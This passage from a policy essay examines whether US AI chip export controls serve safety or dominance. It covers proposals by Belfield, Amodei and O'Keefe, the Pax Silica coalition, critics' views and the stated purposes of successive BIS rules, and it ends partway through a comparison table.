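Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so if a country broke the rules, the coalition could soon make it uncompetitive at the frontier by withholding the next generation, without having to seize anything. The country could still do a great deal with the chips it had,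 so the sanction would protect against new capabilities better than against existing ones.

Belfield wants the agreement to cover only the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates are roughly 1 in 400,000 chips. Governments would first register these chips, using reports from as few as six companies. Second, they would make each holder responsible for chips that went missing. Third, they would require hardware that could reveal a chip's location or limit its use. They would make access depend on safety only in the fourth step.

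The order makes practical sense because a coalition can't withhold chips it can't track. But a government could take the three tracking steps, have much tighter controls, and never add the safety condition. The location requirement in the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would carry out part of the hardware step on its own.

Belfield expects regulated countries to support the agreement out of self-interest, because they would not want to supply a "compute haven" whose weak rules attracted developers. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but lacked strong rules for frontier AI when he wrote, might resent the conditions. He expects critics to say of a chip agreement what they say of the NPT, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that are not. He answers that the export controls already divide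 the world this way and are unlikely to go away. This is a good reason to prefer his agreement to the present controls, but it won't persuade someone who objects to both.

### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's objection

Amodei outlined a coalition of his own in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. In his "entente", democracies secure their supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay their rivals' access to chips and chipmaking tools. The democracies use AI to gain military superiority, and offer its benefits to countries that support their strategy for promoting democracy. Their rivals eventually become so isolated that they are better off accepting the offer than competing.

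Amodei also compares his plan to Atoms for Peace, but in his plan countries earn the entente's benefits by taking its side, whereas O'Keefe would ask them to regulate dangerous AI. The entente's members also have to move fast, and Amodei's plan has no safety rule that could require them to stop.

In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China, because in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) "the only winners will be machines". The strategy assumes that whoever builds such a system first will control it, but the builder's nationality makes no difference if nobody can control it.

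Tegmark's conclusion depends on whether developers learn to control a system before it becomes capable enough to cause disaster. If a leading developer could build and test the system in a sealed laboratory, a democratic lead might still make the world safer. Otherwise, the entente's speed would only bring the disaster sooner. His objection is weaker against Chips for Peace, whose members, if they enforced its rule, would hold back any model they could not make safe.

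A critic in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs makes a more political complaint, finding it simplistic to divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies and objecting to giving such power to an American military under the current president. O'Keefe's plan is open to the same objection because it also centres on the United States, though its rules would at least apply to the American government itself.

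By 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing, slower development and safety talks with China as well as chip controls. These are most of the elements of O'Keefe's bargain, but he does not make them conditional on one another. If Congress rejected the testing and kept the controls, nothing would oblige the United States to offer China or anyone else a better deal.

### Whether denying others a technology creates a duty

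The coalition proposals also suggest a criticism of unilateral controls, which one state sets on its own and without agreed duties for itself. The criticism has three premises.

1. A state that denies others a technology because it is dangerous owes restraint in its own use of it.
2. A coalition agreement writes that duty down.
3. A unilateral control that aims at dominance keeps the denial and drops the duty.

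If all three are true, the United States cannot justify its controls as a safety policy until it accepts duties of its own.

The case for the duty of restraint is that AI accidents may harm people in other countries. O'Keefe told Frazier and colleagues that rich countries are on course to keep many of AI's benefits while exposing the whole world to its largest harms. If American officials tell a Brazilian company that it can't have chips because AI is dangerous, the company can reasonably ask what they are doing about the dangers of AI developed in California.

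Safety duties can make sense even if the danger depends on who holds the technology, as Amodei's comparison between selling chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea implies. We let pharmacists keep morphine that we would never sell to a child, but we also require them to lock it up and account for it, so the example supports safety duties as much as it supports restricting who holds the technology. Trusting a developer's intentions also addresses only deliberate misuse, and an American developer can lose control of a model too.

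A better reply is that export controls can reduce risk even without safety duties. In the earlier example of five American developers and one Chinese developer, excluding the Chinese developer cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe even though the American developers changed nothing.

Now suppose that American safety rules halve the risk from each American developer:

| | Chinese developer as risky as the others (1 per cent) | Chinese developer five times as risky (5 per cent) |
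|---|---|---|
| **Neither policy** | 5.9 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| **Chip controls only** | 4.9 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| **American safety rules only** | 3.5 per cent | 7.4 per cent |
| **Both** | 2.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

The numbers are invented, and they rest on the assumption that the controls exclude the Chinese developer completely without making anyone else less careful. Under those assumptions, the controls reduce risk in either column without any duty attached. But all the remaining risk then comes from American developers, so a policy that never restrains them misses a large further reduction. The first premise is therefore sound as a claim about fairness and about what the controls fail to do, but it doesn't show that they do no good.

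### Whether a coalition would deliver the duty

Coalitions are slow to set up institutions. States founded the IAEA in 1957 but agreed on a standard form of nuclear inspection only in the early 1970s. Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Amodei expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, an agency like the IAEA could easily arrive too late.

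The United States could restrict chips much sooner. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that officials built on a legal tool Washington had already used in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC.

This is a good reason to start with unilateral controls, and O'Keefe and Belfield both build on the existing ones, but it is a weaker reason to stop there. Allies can also move fairly quickly when they want to, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 when they agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But they would probably take longer to agree on limits for their own AI developers, and the United States would probably take longer to accept limits on its companies.

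Allies may also free-ride by taking the shared technology and leaving others to enforce the rules. JOLT Digest warns that recipients could exploit American technology without giving anything back, or even use it against the United States. O'Keefe's related concern is that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Access to models that run in someone else's data centre would be safer because the coalition could switch it off, but this would also make it less attractive to a country that wants independence.

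Even a written duty may not change much. The nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. But the promise has had some use, because other states can press the nuclear powers on it at the treaty's regular review conferences, and they often do. A country that loses access to chips under a unilateral control has no similar promise to point to. The second premise is therefore true, but a written duty is only a first step towards compliance.

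### Whether unilateral controls drop the duty

McGuire's account supports the claim that the controls aim at dominance. He says Biden officials wanted to keep as large a lead over China as possible, and that this should remain the "North Star" of American policy. He names no lead that would be enough. An official with this aim would always have a reason to tighten the controls, and the aim itself gives no reason to slow down at home.

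But a state can restrain itself without a coalition. Congress could pass a strict safety law and leave the chip controls as they are. The controls would still be unilateral, but the charge that the United States had dropped its duty would be much weaker. So the third premise depends on what American law requires and how American developers behave. A domestic law would still be easier to abandon than an agreement, because Congress could repeal it without consulting other countries.

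Supporters of the controls can also argue that the safety duty comes later. Belfield thinks tighter controls preserve the option of using chips as leverage for a safety agreement. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, it would have less reason to accept inspections to get them. A critic who wants an agreement might therefore support unilateral controls for now.

Leverage from export controls does nothing for safety unless someone eventually uses it for that. It also shrinks as China learns to make its own chips, so the United States has limited time to use it. Washington has already traded some of it for money. When President Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, he asked for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Secure Chips Agreement would instead have made sales conditional on a system for regulating frontier AI that outsiders could check.

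### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the coalition's declaration had 25 signatories. The European Union joined in June, citing secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

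The declaration contains no AI safety commitment. It comes closest when it calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, but it doesn't define the phrase (copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). It doesn't mention testing models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and it places no limits on what members may build.

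NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version of the Pax Silica text, with references to "coercive dependencies" and control by "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese copy has "excessive dependencies" and omits the countries of concern, and The Korea Times (2025) quotes the same milder wording. The harsher version targets rivals such as China more openly, but neither version includes a safety duty.

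Pax Silica matches the other two parts of Chips for Peace only loosely. Members say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. This resembles benefit-sharing, but partners get help buying American products, and nobody has to subsidise poorer countries. On nonproliferation, the declaration says cooperation matters in enforcing each member's own policies to protect sensitive technologies, but it does not require members to adopt any particular export control. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the initiative a complete reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because it promised partners access without licence requirements.

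In June 2026 the coalition produced a second text, which, unlike the first, discusses regulation. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that signatories will champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test, deploy and scale AI. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), by the specialist news service MLex, summarised it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. ITIF counted 35 signatories by August. The statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI, and a government could sign it and still require safety tests, but it pushes members in the opposite direction from O'Keefe's first commitment.

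Defenders could fairly say that Pax Silica is an economic pact and was never presented as a safety treaty. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* suggests turning it into a zone with shared AI regulation, mainly so that members can sell products to one another more easily. Those shared rules could include safety standards. For now, though, Pax Silica shows that allies can sign up quickly when an agreement requires little of them, and that a coalition doesn't automatically bring safety duties.

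It also lacked signatures from some of the countries a chip coalition needs most. According to the Atlantic Council, the Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, were taking part in the spring of 2026 but had not signed. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, complained that members' commitments were vague. It also cited the technology policy analyst Pablo Chavez, who criticized Washington for exempting itself by deciding to sell H200s to China while asking partners to coordinate their own controls.

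## The case that the controls pursue dominance and raise the danger

Chavez wanted Washington to follow the chip policy it urges on its partners, but other critics object to the policy itself. They say that the United States restricts chips to dominate AI, that calling the controls a safety measure misleads people, and that the controls make a catastrophe more likely.

In this account, American officials and companies describe a race with China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, although China shows few signs of racing. The supposed race justifies cutting China off from chips and gives American developers an excuse to avoid regulation. China concludes that the United States wants to hold it down, so it stops listening to American warnings about AI and starts to race in earnest. Both countries then build systems that nobody can control, sooner than they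 would have otherwise.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

The policy researcher Zilan Qian objects to the label in her essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post disputing her essay, her central claim is that Americans who equate export controls with AI safety hold back safety work in China and elsewhere. The post concedes a good deal to her, but its summary may miss her best points.

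Qian describes AI researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed that those nationals supported it. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help. She cites the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

A critic who replied to these researchers thinks they made a reasoning mistake. They argue that everyone wants to lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Because this risk grows as powerful AI spreads, and export controls limit the spread, they conclude that everyone should support the controls. The critic says they overlook who keeps the chips. A researcher in Beijing can agree that very few people should control powerful AI and still object if all of them are American. According to the critic, the controls create winners and losers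 but still lower existential risk.

The author also argues that the controls do not rule out working with China on safety, because different organisations can do each job. While the American government and the think tank RAND work on controls, METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, can work with Chinese developers. The author most favours combining controls and engagement, and prefers controls alone to engagement alone. The author compares this to nuclear policy, in which countries can stop others from getting the bomb and still cooperate on power stations and waste.

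The comparison to nonproliferation suits a country with no frontier developers better than it suits China. Nonproliferation mostly keeps weapons from states that have none, while Chinese companies are already within months of the American frontier. The controls are closer to trying to slow the Soviet bomb programme in 1950 while asking Soviet engineers to cooperate on reactor safety. That might have worked, but the attempt to slow the programme would have given the Soviet government more reason to refuse.

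The author concedes that keeping China from building frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because today's models seem well short of dangerous. The author would rather ban chip sales to China but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The United States did nearly the opposite in 2026, easing sales of the H200 in January and restricting large rentals in November. The author's judgement about danger has also become harder to defend since Claude Mythos Preview showed its skill at finding software flaws. Someone who shares the author's other premises would probably now want tighter limits on Chinese frontier models.

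Both writers accept that researchers shouldn't present the controls to Chinese colleagues as a shared project. They don't settle whether the controls lower existential risk. The reply assumes they do, by limiting the spread of AI, but Qian's objection to the name could be right even if that assumption is true. Neither writer estimates how much the lost engagement would have improved safety.

### Who says there is a race

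Many supporters of the controls assume that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls this story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence for this view in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

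Part of the case concerns who has warned about losing to China in AI and what they wanted. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

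Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It is mostly about spreading AI through industry. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore" ways to develop general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Chinese developers also have far less money. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

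This is good evidence about the Chinese government's priorities, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Their spending is modest, but Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that Chinese developers have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on larger models. If that explains the spending, the controls may be part of the reason China isn't racing, which supports the case for them. If Beijing instead cares more about factories and economic growth, the controls prevent less and could provoke the race they are meant to help the US win. The controls have been in force since before ChatGPT came out, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

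The lead-time argument also doesn't depend on what Beijing wants. A manager in California might cut short a safety test because DeepSeek has released a good, cheap model, even if the Chinese government cares only about factory robots. But some of the pressure on American developers may come from the belief that China is racing, and better information about China could relieve that part without chip controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because he fears that China may start racing in response.

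### What racing might cost

Even if there is a race, winning it may not be worth what countries give up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should drop safety rules to get ahead in AI. He says that its supporters promise a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security, and that all three promises are false.

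Abiri disputes the promise of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A country that drops its safety rules therefore gets a brief advantage and keeps the risks. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then help for people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually AI that its developers cannot control.

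His figures don't show how long a lead lasts, though. If the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 88, the Chinese developer could be a month or a year behind, depending on how hard the last two points are to gain. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is more useful, and it still fits his view that leads are short. His case that regulation helps innovation is less convincing. He says environmental standards created Tesla and BYD, but those standards gave carmakers a new product to sell. Testing whether a model might escape its developer's control doesn't obviously give AI developers a new product.

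Abiri argues against deregulation, but a government could restrict chips and still regulate its own developers strictly, as O'Keefe proposes. Abiri's point about short leads still matters for Amodei's argument, which depends on a long lead. Amodei would answer that the export controls are supposed to provide that long lead.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing. First, the United States might lose the race. Second, the race might lead to war if leaders misjudge the balance of power or let AI make military decisions, or if a crisis over Taiwan escalates. Third, both countries might lose control of the AI they build.

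The paper ranks loss of control as the worst of the three risks and argues that a race makes it more likely. Racing leaves less time to work out how to make AI do what its designers intend, and it draws money and people away from that work. It also encourages secrecy, which makes joint safety research harder. Even developers who try to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. If nine companies refuse to release a dangerous system, it will still be released if a tenth has it and wrongly thinks it is safe.

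Rendall and colleagues also answer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the lead-time argument. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that China would first have to refrain from a preventive attack while the United States pulled ahead. The United States would then have to persuade or force China to accept its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. American leaders would also have to care about safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

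The doubt about American leaders is equally a problem for Amodei, who also needs them to use a lead well. The other objections are mostly to an all-out American sprint. Amodei supports export controls as an alternative to sprinting, and the paper doesn't argue that restricting chips itself causes the danger. It also suggests ways to improve safety that would be compatible with the controls. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could similarly share research on controlling AI while still refusing to sell chips.

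### How the controls look from China

The Chinese government says the controls are meant to hold China back. On 17 November 2026, the day after the rule on overseas data centres came out, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country imposes its law on what people do in others. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports his charge that Washington keeps stretching national security to suppress China's high-tech industries.

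Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, but also asked for consultation. The ministry said the rule broke with what the two presidents had agreed. The timing added to the offence. According to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, Xi Jinping was days away from hosting Donald Trump for their third summit of the year, and officials were about to hold their first dialogue on AI safety. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Guo repeated his position after Trump said he wanted to sell China only less advanced chips.

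In these reports, both ministries treat the rule as a matter of trade and sovereignty. Neither mentions AI safety or addresses the argument that the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe. Beijing has an obvious interest in getting the chips, just as Anthropic has an interest in keeping them from its competitors.

Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments were driving Washington's "technological containment" of China. He thinks the Commerce Department hurried the November rule because it had to show its critics that it hadn't gone soft on China.

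Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, is more concerned with how the rivalry affects cooperation. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) says that Washington has moved towards strategic competition, and that safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together. An article from her research centre, Tsinghua CISS, warns that treating too much technology as a security matter could split the world into rival blocs, and says that this makes talks on military AI more urgent. A Chinese engineer's widely shared rebuttal to Amodei focuses less on containment. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* presents it as an argument that the technology will spread anyway.

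Critics outside China also say that Washington defines national security too broadly. The consultant Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that officials set out to protect a small set of critical technologies and ended up covering large parts of the chip industry. The record since 2022 supports his argument, but the controls have broadened partly because officials wanted more power over a rival and partly because companies kept finding ways around them.

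### Whether the motive is dominance

American leaders leave little doubt that they want to dominate AI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the country is in a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, Axios reporters who had spoken privately to senior Biden officials concluded that every move was meant to stop China from getting there first.

Even critics of the controls acknowledge that concern about safety was also present early on. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo says that people working on AI alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, first popularised the idea of using compute as a chokepoint. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the people whose work led to the 2022 controls.

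The controls may never have had one agreed aim. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal. She said "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without deciding how to tell whether it was working. This fits Chen's account of departmental rivalry better than it fits the idea of a single plan for containment.

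Officials who want dominance can also disagree about what to do with chips. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology. He preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China a reason to make its own. On this view, selling chips to China helps the United States win. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls, including the H200 sales, as a sign that the government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. They may be right, but some of the officials who loosened the controls had a different idea of how to win the race. The government tightened the controls again a month after the paper appeared.

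The critics are largely right that officials want dominance, but that motive explains less about the policy than the critics think, because it has led officials both to block chip sales and to allow them.

### Whether the safety label misleads

Calling the controls a safety measure misleads people who take it to mean that the rules make anyone build AI more carefully, or that everyone benefits. Whether the rules require careful development depends on their text. Some countries lose, as already conceded in the reply to Qian.

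Some American officials also use "safety" to mean American leadership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped to direct the November rule, wrote that the real danger to AI safety is a world in which another country gets to "set the global standard", Transformer reports. Under that definition, an American model that escaped its developer's control would not threaten safety. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* also stretches the word to cover human rights abuses committed with AI, and expresses hope that the controls will make authoritarian regimes harder to protect. Those are serious concerns, but a Chinese official who hears "AI safety" used this way can reasonably conclude that it includes weakening his government.

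The damage may be smaller than Qian fears. Although Amodei supports the controls, an influential Chinese technology account earnestly summarized *The Adolescence of Technology* the day after he published it, and called him "gentle and elegant". AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites this as an example of how well China's technology media receive such writing. But those readers aren't the officials who decide whether to negotiate.

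Dropping the word "safety" wouldn't solve the problem either. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. In that case, American officials did harm by saying openly what they wanted. Supporters could more accurately say that the controls may make the world safer at China's expense, but Chinese officials would probably still dislike the controls.

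### Whether the controls make a catastrophe more likely

For the controls to raise the total risk, the danger they create must be greater than the danger they remove. The earlier example of five American developers and one Chinese developer, each with a 1 per cent yearly risk, rested on the assumption that excluding the Chinese developer made nobody else less careful. Critics reject that assumption, so suppose that the controls do make the American developers more reckless. If *c* is the Chinese developer's risk without the controls, the benefit disappears when each American developer's risk reaches *p*, where:

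(1 − p)⁵ = 0.99⁵ × (1 − c)

If the Chinese developer had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the controls would do more harm than good by raising each American developer's risk by more than a fifth, to above about 1.2 per cent. If the Chinese developer's chance were 5 per cent, the American risk would have to about double. If the controls only halved a 1 per cent Chinese risk, an increase of a tenth in the American risk would be enough.

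The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how well the controls work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls on their own will largely fail to slow Chinese AI or give the United States more time. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) similarly argues that controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI. If these critics are right, the controls remove little danger, so even a small rise in recklessness could outweigh the benefit.

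Critics suggest two main ways the controls could make developers more reckless. One is by provoking China to race, but the critics' own evidence so far counts against this. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute after more than three years of controls, and Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. Critics can still reasonably worry that China might start racing later, especially if Beijing comes to believe that superintelligence is close.

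The controls could also raise the danger through American politics, if they strengthen the story of a race and lawmakers then drop safety rules. But companies were already using China as an argument against regulation by 2018, four years before the controls, and some of them don't want the controls. Meta funded a group whose advertisements warned about the race with China, and whose head argued that state AI laws would let China surge ahead. Meta also belongs to an industry association that has resisted tighter chip restrictions, according to Transformer. If Congress abolished the controls, these companies could keep making the same argument, perhaps more effectively, because Chinese developers would have more chips.

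The controls could also raise the risk by making an agreement with China harder to reach. Beijing was initially cool towards the Biden administration's proposals for AI talks, partly because of the controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The harm could be great if only an agreement can prevent the worst outcomes.

The critics' case that the controls make catastrophe more likely is therefore weaker than their case about the motive and the safety label, and they could be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Suppose an official restricts chips purely to keep America dominant, and calls it a safety policy because that wins votes. If the policy keeps a careless Chinese developer from building a dangerous model, and American developers become only slightly less careful, a catastrophe becomes less likely. The critics would be right about the official's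 motive and that he misled the public, but they would need a different argument for lifting the restrictions.

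## What the rules themselves ask for

Every export control has a stated purpose, a set of restricted buyers, and terms on which those buyers can still get chips, so anyone can check the published text against the claim that the controls serve safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has justified all its main chip rules as protecting American national security. Only the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to treating very capable AI models as a danger in themselves, and the government never enforced it.

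### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, described the new policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule came out. He said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that in advanced chips he now wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim includes no point at which the United States would give up some of its lead to work on safety.

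Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes BIS's reasons for the October 2022 rule, which are that advanced chips could help China build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, make faster and more accurate military decisions, and commit human rights abuses. These are all things the Chinese government might do on purpose with AI that works as intended, and the list doesn't include accidents or loss of control.

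The rule restricted buyers in China regardless of how they planned to use the chips. An online shop and a missile laboratory needed the same licence, and officials would deny it to both by default. The main exception was for operations in China owned by American and allied companies, whose applications officials reviewed case by case. A Chinese developer could not qualify for the chips by testing its models or refusing to work for the army.

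The Bureau of Industry and Security said the October 2023 rules had a similar purpose, to keep China from getting technology that would modernise its armed forces. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) argues that the main concern was to keep the United States ahead in AI. It points out that ChatGPT and similar products had shown what large models could do in the year between the two sets of rules.

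BIS also made some sales easier in 2023. Mondaq reported that sellers could export certain weaker chips after notifying the government, and that officials would review sales of some products facing foreign competition with a presumption of approval. Access still depended on the chip, the market and the buyer's nationality.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS promised to address "only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development". The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), whose members sell chips, quoted this promise and objected that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream computing products, including older chips already in use around the world.

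In a fact sheet published with the rule, the White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "the national security risks associated with AI", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Preventing such misuse is part of AI safety, though the fact sheet's warning was about who has the technology.

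BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about two and a half times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. An American developer would have needed a licence to send such a model to a customer in India, but not to publish it for anyone to download, because American export law generally does not cover published information. The control therefore protected against theft and private transfers but not against publication, which cannot be reversed.

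Businesses in the middle group of countries could bypass the national caps on chips if they agreed to security and human rights standards, according to The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025). BIS had started a similar programme for approved data centres three months earlier. Its stated aim, according to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), was to build "trusted ecosystems for the responsible use" of advanced chips.

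Of all the rules, these standards came closest to making access depend on safety. Good data-centre security makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model. But an operator could meet the standards without anyone testing what its customers' models could do, and companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries could not use this route.

Countries in the middle group could also roughly double their chip caps by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy. The Biden administration was willing to allow more chip exports in return for policy commitments, and a later government could have added AI safety to those commitments. When BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, it also ended the programme for approved data centres, according to the National Law Review.

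### The H200 terms

The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 lets Chinese companies buy a powerful chip directly, on conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). A seller's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to American users. The buyer must check its customers so that companies the United States has blacklisted cannot rent the chips. A qualified outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

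The laboratory tests whether the chip matches its technical description. BIS does not ask for an outside test of any model the buyer trains on the chip.

The volume limit has little to do with dangerous capabilities either. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship 500,000 to China, about ten times as many chips as Amodei thought DeepSeek had in early 2025 and about 30 times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The limit keeps American customers well ahead of Chinese customers in total chips, whereas a cap meant to prevent dangerous training would probably restrict how many chips one developer could combine.

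President Trump's decision to allow the sales included a 25 per cent share of the revenue for the US government, though this is not one of the licensing conditions. *Sharper* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes his earlier 15 per cent deal on weaker chips as a change of course after years of restrictions. A fee doesn't change what a buyer does with a chip. Trump may have thought these chips posed little danger, but then safety was not the reason for restricting them.

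### The November 2026 rule

The rule on overseas data centres comes closer to what worries people about frontier AI, because it deals directly with training advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train such models on American chips. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

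This exemption shows that BIS can base a rule on how a chip is used. To qualify, a data centre must run only recommender systems on the exempt chips and file a report. BIS could require developers to file similar reports on their safety tests, though it would need far more expertise to check them.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), if a Singaporean company rents chips in Malaysia to train a model for a Chinese company, the chips count as serving the Chinese company. A data centre that serves Chinese customers above the limit can apply for a licence, and officials will decide case by case. For the five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling, officials will also consider how well the country's government controls exports and works with BIS on enforcement. The exemption for American companies in those countries doesn't depend on how they test their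 models.

The rule may also lack a firm legal basis. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and had supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate such rentals. It now says that some large rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this surprising because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting.

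### What the five rules have in common

| Rule | Does its stated purpose name risks from AI systems themselves? | Does it ask anything of American AI developers? | Does access depend on the buyer's safety practice? | Can a buyer or country trade money or concessions for access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | No, it names weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | No | No, mainly on location and ownership | Not under the rule |
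| **October 2023** | No, it names military modernisation | No | No, mainly on the chip, location and ownership | Not under the rule |
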